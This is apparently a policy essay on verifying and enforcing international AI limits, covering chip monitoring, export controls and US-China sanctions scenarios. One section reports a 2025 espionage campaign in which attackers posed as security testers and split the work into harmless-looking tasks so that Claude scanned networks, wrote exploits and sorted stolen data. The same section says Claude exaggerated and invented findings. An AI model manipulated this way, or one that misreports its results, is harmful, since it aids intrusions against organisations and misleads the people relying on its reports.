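The experience with chemical weapons is only partly useful for AI, because the two differ on several points that affect enforcement.

| | Chemical weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Residues in soil, blood and munitions, sometimes with impurities that point to a stockpile | Computer records that an attacker can delete or fake; chips, buildings and power use for large-scale training |
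| Civilian use | Many ingredients have ordinary uses, but a shell filled with sarin has none | The same model can repair software or break into it |
| Copying | Requires chemicals, equipment and skilled staff | Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them |
| Private firms | Mostly supply ingredients and equipment | Build and run the systems, and hold the records of their use |
| Visibility before harm | Inspectors with access can find plants and stocks | Large data centres are visible, but a harmful instruction to a model usually isn't |

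AI capabilities are easy to copy, which weakens any attempt to deny a state the means to misuse them. A company can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation, without obtaining the better model's files. AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers of copying American models' capabilities this way since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China rejected the claim. But a state that has copied a model still needs chips to run it, and many more to run it on a large scale.

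Biological weapons may be a better precedent for AI than chemical ones, because a small amount of material can be enough to grow more. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a large weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame this partly on the convention's reliance on states' own reports. They also note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies could make the same objection, since an inspector who can copy a model's files can steal the company's most valuable product.

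The role of private firms also has advantages. A Dutch trader who shipped thiodiglycol to Iraq couldn't stop Iraq from making mustard gas with it once it was delivered. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use the model and cut them off. Much of the evidence of a state's misuse then belongs to the company, and other governments have to decide whether that evidence is credible.

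### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

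The attackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

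Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and speed of the requests, which at times came several per second. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. People had also built the system that directed Claude, and Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part of the operation.

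The published report gives no evidence for naming China. Klein gave some reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he couldn't disclose.

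The working hours are weak evidence. Several other countries share China's time zone, and a careful impostor could keep Chinese hours and holidays. The overlap with earlier groups would be much stronger evidence if the attackers used servers that only one group controls, rather than tools that anyone can download. Outsiders can't tell which they used, because Anthropic didn't publish the details.

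Anthropic also left out "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the computers that attackers used. Organisations can compare these with their own records to check whether the same group has attacked them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the omission with a recent advisory by the American cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign. Klein said that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

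Outsiders could check parts of Anthropic's account. The organisations it notified could examine their own networks, and companies with the indicators could compare them with what they knew about Chinese hackers. But only Anthropic had the full record of what the attackers asked Claude to do, so nobody else could easily test its estimate of the AI's share of the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, complained that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in.

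Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model when they could have avoided detection by using a private one. She suggested that they might have wanted Washington to see what they could do. They may also have wanted the best tool available and expected their cover story to hold. Either way, this case was unusually easy to detect, because a state that runs its own model leaves no record with a foreign company.

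China's foreign ministry said it opposed hacking and dismissed "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Anthropic has an interest in the accusation, because it competes with Chinese developers and a story about Claude's power also promotes its product. But it was also admitting that spies had tricked Claude, so it probably didn't invent the campaign. The attribution to China seems plausible, though much less well supported than the OPCW's findings about Syrian sarin.

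Anthropic banned the accounts over about ten days, improved its detection systems, and informed the authorities. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked the company to testify, and its members focused on the case at a hearing that December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. No government appears to have imposed sanctions on China specifically for this campaign. Even with perfect proof, sanctions would have been hard to justify as enforcement of a ban, because international law doesn't clearly forbid espionage.

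Anthropic gave outsiders more information in a later case. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes someone who used AI to automate attacks on military intelligence targets in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The company considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Other investigators can at least compare the attacks with what they know about that group.

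### Checking limits on AI development

Researchers' proposals for checking whether states are keeping to a limit on AI development rely mostly on the specialised chips needed to train advanced models. Few companies can make these chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips were being used as their owners claimed, and that nobody had a hidden supply.

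A registry of chips would record each one when it left the factory and follow it to its data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is more reliable than looking for secret data centres, which could be hard to find and could work together over long distances. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. These inspections need no new technology, but they need the host government's permission.

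Future chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place.

Inspectors could ask a data centre to account for its chips' time, because knowing where chips are doesn't show what they are doing. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If a banned training run would take 5 million chip-hours and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million are too few for the run. But four such data centres would together have 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours, which would be enough if they could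 split the work. If a better training method cut the requirement to 1.5 million, one data centre would be enough.

Inspectors could check the owner's account by rerunning a sample of the declared work and seeing whether they got the same results. They would have to do this on computers that both sides trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Devices attached to the chips could provide further evidence by intercepting data passing between the chips or measuring the chips' electricity use.

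Another option is to make the banned training impractical. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The owner could still run a chatbot but couldn't efficiently train a large model across the groups. This would need monitoring, but inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

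People can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Large AI projects employ many people, and any of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. Soviet defectors show that insiders can expose a secret programme, but that it can take many years. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the other state's consent, though other governments may not believe their reports, especially after the American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

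The table summarises what the two studies conclude about each method.

| Method | What it could show | Available now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and counting chips | Where declared chips are | Yes, with access | Smuggled chips; doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | No, needs more secure chips | Tampering |
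| Accounting for chip time and rerunning work | Whether enough unexplained time remains for a violation | No | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether activity matches the declared work | No | A determined state could probably fool current versions |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently train a large model together | Likely with minor changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and monitoring |
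| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Hidden chips, projects or orders | Yes | Hard for other states to check |

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that six separate kinds of evidence, from features built into chips to intelligence gathering, could eventually make cheating difficult. But they admit that the technical methods will probably be easy to get around until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that most of their proposals need years of research. They also assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work, but such a system would most need to monitor the governments least likely to cooperate.

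Chip monitoring could support a limit on training, though no treaty contains one, but it would do little to show that a state had used AI to attack a power grid or design a toxin. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. An intelligence agency can run a hacking model on far fewer, and a drone can select targets using a chip it carries.

An AI treaty could make violations easier to prove by requiring states to accept inspections and treating refusal as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that governments already take refusal as a sign of cheating in nuclear non-proliferation. Wasil and colleagues recount that in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach of New START, a treaty limiting both countries' nuclear weapons, because Russia had refused to reschedule inspections and hadn't attended meetings of the treaty's commission.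 The United States didn't have to find any extra warheads to prove this. But Russia suspended its participation the next month. Both countries said they would respect the limits on warheads, though neither could inspect the other's weapons to check.

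## Enforcing AI limits against the United States or China

The states that enforced the ban on chemical weapons were usually much stronger than the ones they accused. The United States could fire missiles at Syria or lead an embargo against Iraq with little fear of retaliation. Even Russia, the most powerful state accused of using gas in recent years, has an economy less than a tenth the size of America's. No country has such an advantage over the United States or China. Together they account for over 40% of the world's economic output and nearly all of the most advanced AI models, and each can veto any measure in the UN Security Council.

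The United States and China control most of the tools that other states would use against them. The United States runs the dollar system and designs the best AI chips, while China refines minerals that foreign factories need. Each is therefore both a possible violator and the only state strong enough to do much about a violation by the other.

### A coalition led by both powers

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition against building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Members would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban is strict,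 since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted number of operations.

Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored data centre. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, 16 chips would need roughly five years to reach the limit.

The coalition would use sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against a state that refused to cooperate. If necessary, it would disrupt the state's AI project directly. This could work well against a third country. The United States and China would lose some trade, but few governments could hold out against both.

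Enforcement would work much less well if the United States or China were the violator. They would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, so a vote on a Chinese breach would probably split one to one. Adding members could produce a majority, but it wouldn't add a third power able to enforce the decision.

Scher and colleagues rely on governments' fear of superintelligence, which they think could well kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that shared this view would gain nothing by cheating. The value of a violation (V) would then be negative, so the two powers would have to reassure each other but would hardly need threats. The agreement would be most fragile if one government decided that it could build such a system safely. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist yet.

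### Licences built into chips

A chip could enforce a limit itself if it needed permission to keep working. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a version in which each chip would carry a digital licence for a certain amount of computing. Once the chip had used this up, its owner would need a new licence, which the issuer could refuse to a violator. Unlike an export ban, this would affect chips the violator had already bought.

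The issuer would lose little by refusing a licence. Chipmakers would lose more, because customers don't want a product that a foreign government can switch off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China, which Nvidia denied existed. China would probably prefer its own chips to licensed American ones, and licences controlled by Washington would not restrain the United States.

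The two governments could instead make every chip require a licence from both of them. But each could then shut down the other's AI industry during a quarrel over tariffs. Longer licences would reduce this danger, but they would also give a violator more time to finish a banned training run. Older chips, which have no such mechanism, would keep working without a licence.

### Market access for certified countries

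Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify whether each country regulates civilian AI properly. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries AI chips. Customs officials would do most of the enforcing, and importers and their customers would pay for it.

Losing certification would be disastrous for a medium-sized exporter, but refusing American or Chinese goods would be disastrous for many importers as well, since almost anything from either country could soon involve AI somewhere in its production. The scheme also does not cover military projects.

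The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already works somewhat like this. It has put South Africa and Turkey on its "grey list", which makes banks more careful about doing business there. It has never listed the United States, although in 2016 its evaluators gave the country the lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies. The United States did well on many other standards, so its absence from the list isn't proof of favouritism. But because it has never been listed, nobody knows whether such a list would work against a country of that size.

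### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that comes close to dominating the world through AI, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think governments should make the threat clearer so that nobody has to carry it out.

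Either country could act against the other without a vote or help from an ally. A cyberattack would cost much less than a trade embargo, but the damage might not last. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran's enrichment programme recovered within about a year. A missile strike on a data centre would do more lasting damage, but it could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is hard to believe.

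The threat also depends on both governments recognising the same point at which a project becomes dangerous. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but the same data centre could be training a coding assistant or a system that designs its own successor. A government that attacks before it is certain may hit a harmless project, but waiting for certainty may leave it too late to stop a dangerous one.

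### Releasing the other side from its promise

Under the general law of treaties, a country may suspend a bilateral treaty if the other side seriously breaks it. If China trained a banned model, the United States could train one too, and fear of this might deter China from cheating.

Suppose an agreement is meant to last ten years. Each power gains 3 points a year while both comply and 1 point a year while both race. A power that cheats gains 5 points a year until the other finds out, after which both race. If both comply for all ten years, each gains 30 points. A power that hides its cheating for two years gains 5 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 18 points, so it does better by complying. Cheating is better only if it stays hidden for more than five years.

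The result is different if a short lead can become permanent. If two years of undetected cheating were enough for that, cheating would bring 5 in each of the ten years, or 50 in total. Trump seems to think of AI this way. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. A government that believes this won't be much deterred by the prospect of a race it expects to have already won.

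Reciprocity requires little sacrifice from the injured power, and some of its officials might welcome the excuse. But it punishes one violation by allowing another. Countries that took no part in the decision would then face two powers racing to build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Denying access to AI chips

Governments have more experience with denying countries chips than with any of these proposals. They can do this because few companies can make the most advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print their finest patterns. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese firms supply essential chemicals and equipment. The United States can influence the whole supply chain because nearly every company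 in it uses American technology.

Washington has used this power against China since 2022, though not consistently.

| Date | American policy on AI chips for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the most advanced chips and of many machines for making them |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the limits |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
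| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The best chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell series, remain banned. Trump suggested in November 2026 that he could allow them in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

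Chinese companies have also found ways around the ban. Until recently, they could legally rent banned chips in other countries, such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that these rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). It forecast nearly a third for the end of 2027, with another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). The 7% figure is especially uncertain because nobody can count smuggled chips directly.

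Disagreement within the American government has made the ban hard to enforce, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department hadn't done so (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over the controversy on 12 November, and Trump helped get him reinstated 11 days later.

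On 16 November the Commerce Department issued the new rule on foreign data centres. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. If a data centre later starts renting to such companies, its operator needs permission for the chips it already has (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

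Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These restrictions resemble the penalty for staying out in the ten-state example. But companies headquartered in the United States can ship to the five countries without the new licences if they report their activities. The rule may therefore send some business to American cloud companies, which makes it cheaper for Washington than most sanctions.

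### Why denial gets weaker

Export controls are better at preserving a lead than at keeping a state below a fixed limit. If the new rule ended all foreign rentals and smuggling, China would lose about 40% of the computing power it is forecast to have at the end of 2027. That would be a serious loss, but better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the threefold rate, after about six months China could do as much with the remaining 60% as it could have done with the full amount at the start. American developers would improve too and keep their lead, but the rule would delay China in passing any fixed level of capability by only about half a year.

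The rule's threshold, equal to about 750 H100 chips, is also better suited to a race than to a ban. A Chinese company that rented slightly fewer chips could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than six weeks.

The United States also imposed its chip controls without any breach of an AI agreement. It can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, much as Russia had little left to lose from chemical sanctions by 2024. Allowing some sales again gave the United States something to withdraw, but China hasn't bought much. Bessent said in November that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

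If he is right, denial will remain powerful for some time, but its effect falls as the target's own production grows. A state that imports 70% of its computing power keeps only 30% after a complete cut-off, while one that imports 30% keeps 70%. A cut-off also leaves the target with the chips it already has, which can run for years. Each new restriction gives China another reason to become self-sufficient, so the United States may be weakening a tool it would need to enforce a later agreement.

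### A confirmed Chinese breach

Suppose the United States and China have joined an agreement that limits training to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors prove that a Chinese state laboratory used a hundred times that many to train a model in a hidden data centre. Most governments accept the evidence, so detection and attribution have succeeded.

Other states first have to decide what to demand. Syria could hand over its shells, and inspectors could watch workers destroy them. But a large AI model fits on a single hard drive, and Barnett points out that nobody could verify that China had deleted every copy. Training may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips are enough to run the finished model. Other states could realistically demand that China close the data centre, give up the chips and accept more intrusive inspections. That would prevent another breach, but China might still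 have a copy of the model it had already trained.

China would veto any order from the Security Council, so the United States would have to act under its own laws. It could stop the remaining chip sales and foreign chip rentals within weeks, and it could cut the laboratory and its suppliers off from the dollar. These measures would cost the United States fairly little. Cutting off China's largest banks would do far more damage to China, but would also disrupt trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

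China would probably retaliate by restricting mineral exports, as it has done over tariffs and earlier chip controls. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Since much of America's defence industry needs Chinese minerals, the cost of retaliation (R) could exceed the cost of the lost trade (C).

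The events of November 2026 give limited evidence of how the two governments weigh these costs. Fear of retaliation didn't stop the United States from announcing its rule on foreign data centres three days before Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)), but a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium sales to the United States. Both sides seem willing to accept limited harm to avoid a larger fight, which suggests the first response to a Chinese breach would be more chip controls and targeted sanctions.

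The US government might go much further if it thought the model threatened American security. In 1990 governments gave up a large part of the world's oil supply because they cared enough about Kuwait, and the benefit of stopping a dangerous AI project (B) could be higher still. But if China also believed the project would decide which country dominated the century, the project's value to China (V) would rise along with B, and sanctions would be less likely to make China give in.

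### What the chip-supplying countries could do

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could add pressure that the United States can't easily apply alone. Each supplies something hard to replace, so it can do a lot of damage without waiting for others to join. But a country that acts alone also faces all of the retaliation. The table shows what each could do if the United States or China breached the limits.

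| Supplier | Against China | Against the United States | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | End its remaining sales of chips and components | Stop making AI chips for American companies | A Chinese blockade in one case, the loss of American protection in the other |
| South Korea | Withhold advanced memory | Withhold advanced memory | Its chipmakers' large factories in China, and its reliance on American troops |
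| Japan | Stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment, and withhold chemicals | The same | Its need for Chinese rare earths, and its alliance with the United States |
| Netherlands | Stop servicing the older machines China has bought | Refuse new machines and servicing to factories in the United States | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation, or a rift with its main NATO ally |

Refusing to service China's chipmaking equipment could matter more than refusing to sell new machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, so it can't threaten to cut off those sales. But Chinese factories own many older machines that need spare parts and foreign engineers. Without that support, production would decline over months, including production of the domestic chips meant to replace imports.

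This would cost the companies a lot of revenue, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. China could also retaliate against other industries. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers began to run short of simple chips within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order in November.

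The suppliers would probably still join the United States in at least some measures after a proven breach. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 under American pressure, without any treaty violation. A breach found by inspectors would give them a better reason to act, and the United States could offer to share minerals with them or protect them from retaliation.

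### A confirmed American breach

Suppose inspectors prove the same thing, with equally good evidence, about an American company that trained the model for the Pentagon. Other states would again have no way to confirm that every copy was gone. The United States would veto Security Council action, so China would have to respond by itself.

China has far fewer suitable tools than the United States. It doesn't control the dollar system, and American AI companies don't need Chinese chips. It could close its market to American firms, but many leading AI companies hardly operate there. It could also withdraw from the agreement and race the United States, but it would start behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

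Minerals would be China's strongest leverage against the United States. In 2025 China used rare earths to get the United States to relax some controls on technology. But giving up a lead in AI is a much bigger concession than selling chip design software again, and a minerals embargo wouldn't stop a data centre that was already running. It would hurt car factories and arms makers, whose owners would then have to persuade the president to give up the AI model. The United States is also paying for new mines and refineries, so the embargo would weaken over time, as chip controls against China do.

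Taiwan and South Korea could hurt American AI far more than China could. If TSMC stopped making chips for American companies, the growth of American computing power would slow sharply. Although TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, most of its production is still in Taiwan. But around 70% of its 2024 revenue came from North American customers, so cutting off American companies would destroy most of its business.

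Even without that loss, Taiwan would be extremely unlikely to do it, because it relies on American weapons and possible American help against a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops. The United States is strategically useful to all four suppliers, so the loss of its help (U) would probably outweigh anything they could gain from enforcing the agreement. They might not even condemn the breach loudly. The European Union could ban the model from its market, which would hurt a company that wanted to sell it but wouldn't affect a military project.

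A 1986 ruling against the United States supports this pessimism. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The UN General Assembly then urged compliance by 94 votes to 3, with no visible effect. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after voters had elected a government friendlier to Washington. In 2025 the United States also sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court for judging it or its allies, so inspectors who reported an American breach might be sanctioned too.

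Pressure from inside the United States could be more effective. American engineers could refuse to work on the project or leak its records, and Congress could cut its funding. In November 2026 a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, was already calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's government faces no elected opposition or independent courts, so foreign states would have to apply more of the pressure there. They also have better tools against China than against the United States, so a sanctioned China could reasonably complain that the agreement was enforceable against only one of its two main members.

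### Would China cheat, and would it matter?

Many American critics of an AI agreement argue that China would break it, and there is some evidence for this. In September 2015, while the Obama administration was threatening sanctions, Xi promised that China wouldn't hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were saying that China was breaking the promise.

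The threat of sanctions may have led to a few quieter years, even against a very large economy. But the promise didn't include inspections, so the United States had to rely on its own detection and couldn't prove much to others. An AI agreement with chip monitoring would be harder to break unnoticed, if the monitoring worked. Scher and colleagues assume that the two powers distrust each other, and their proposal would let each collect its own evidence. China also has reasons for distrust, since the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

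A related objection is that treaties restrain only law-abiding governments and so put them at a disadvantage. Whether this is true depends on how much one side loses when the other cheats. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years, but the United States lost little military strength by obeying it, because its nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. AI is more useful than biological weapons for nearly everything an army or an economy does, so the United States could fall badly behind if it obeyed a limit while China secretly built far more capable systems.

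For that reason, an agreement would have to detect cheating before it produced a decisive lead. Even if it can't, a limit can still restrain outsiders. An extremist group won't obey a treaty, but it will have less access to chips and dangerous models if the two powers control the chips and stop their companies from publishing the models, because it can't build a chip factory itself. Such limits restrain the two powers much less, since they can build or buy what they need.

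### Is the chance to impose limits closing?

Barnett accepts that governments may not want strict limits today, but he worries that they'll be unable to impose them later. He lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how reversible each is. He considers companies' political influence, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak enforcement reversible because governments can change their minds. He thinks the spread of chips would be difficult to reverse. Better training methods and the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, since knowledge of an algorithm can't be erased.

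The figures for algorithmic progress support his concern. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train today. That requirement would drop below the draft agreement's limit in about two years if it fell threefold each year, or in about seven months if it fell sixtyfold each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would cover computers that ordinary businesses own.

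Barnett argues that governments should preserve the option of an agreement now by tracking chips and keeping the supply chain concentrated. One could instead conclude that an agreement would be obsolete before it was negotiated. Tracking chips seems worthwhile even for governments that never want a ban, because they need the same records to enforce export controls. But nobody knows where the point of no return is, as he admits, and a government that acts on every warning about it could accept heavy restrictions to prevent a danger that never appears.

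Keeping the chip supply chain concentrated also conflicts with how the United States uses chips against China. Denying China chips slows its AI development now, but encourages it to build a second supply chain, with factories and machines that no foreign government can monitor. Selling China more chips might keep it dependent for longer, but would also strengthen its AI. No policy can fully achieve both slower Chinese AI and continued dependence. The United States may have achieved little of either by switching between banning chips and selling them.

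### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about enforcing limits on it. In September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House set no date for opening the channel, and it was unclear which incidents the governments would have to report or what information they would share, as InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, pointed out.

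Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would help prepare for a limit based on safety tests, which would require the two sides to agree on what counts as a dangerous result.

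After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced something closer to a ban. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

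By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing. The new understanding between Trump and Xi covers far more weapons, but a government could hardly prove a breach. Neither side has explained which actions count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A commander who approves a machine's list of a thousand targets in one minute could claim to have been involved. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

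The incident channel is more likely to produce something practical. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). This has become a realistic concern because hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI company, during a test in July 2026. Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other.

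Such a channel could prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would also help attribution a little, because a state that promptly reported an escaped agent would be easier to believe than one that stayed silent until investigators found it. But a state could also use the channel to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident, so the other side would need its own evidence.

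The next meeting was due on 27 November, with Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng leading the two teams, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results from it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had already suggested that the modest agreements of September might be close to the most the two countries could manage. Trump has said he wants "reasonable" rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.
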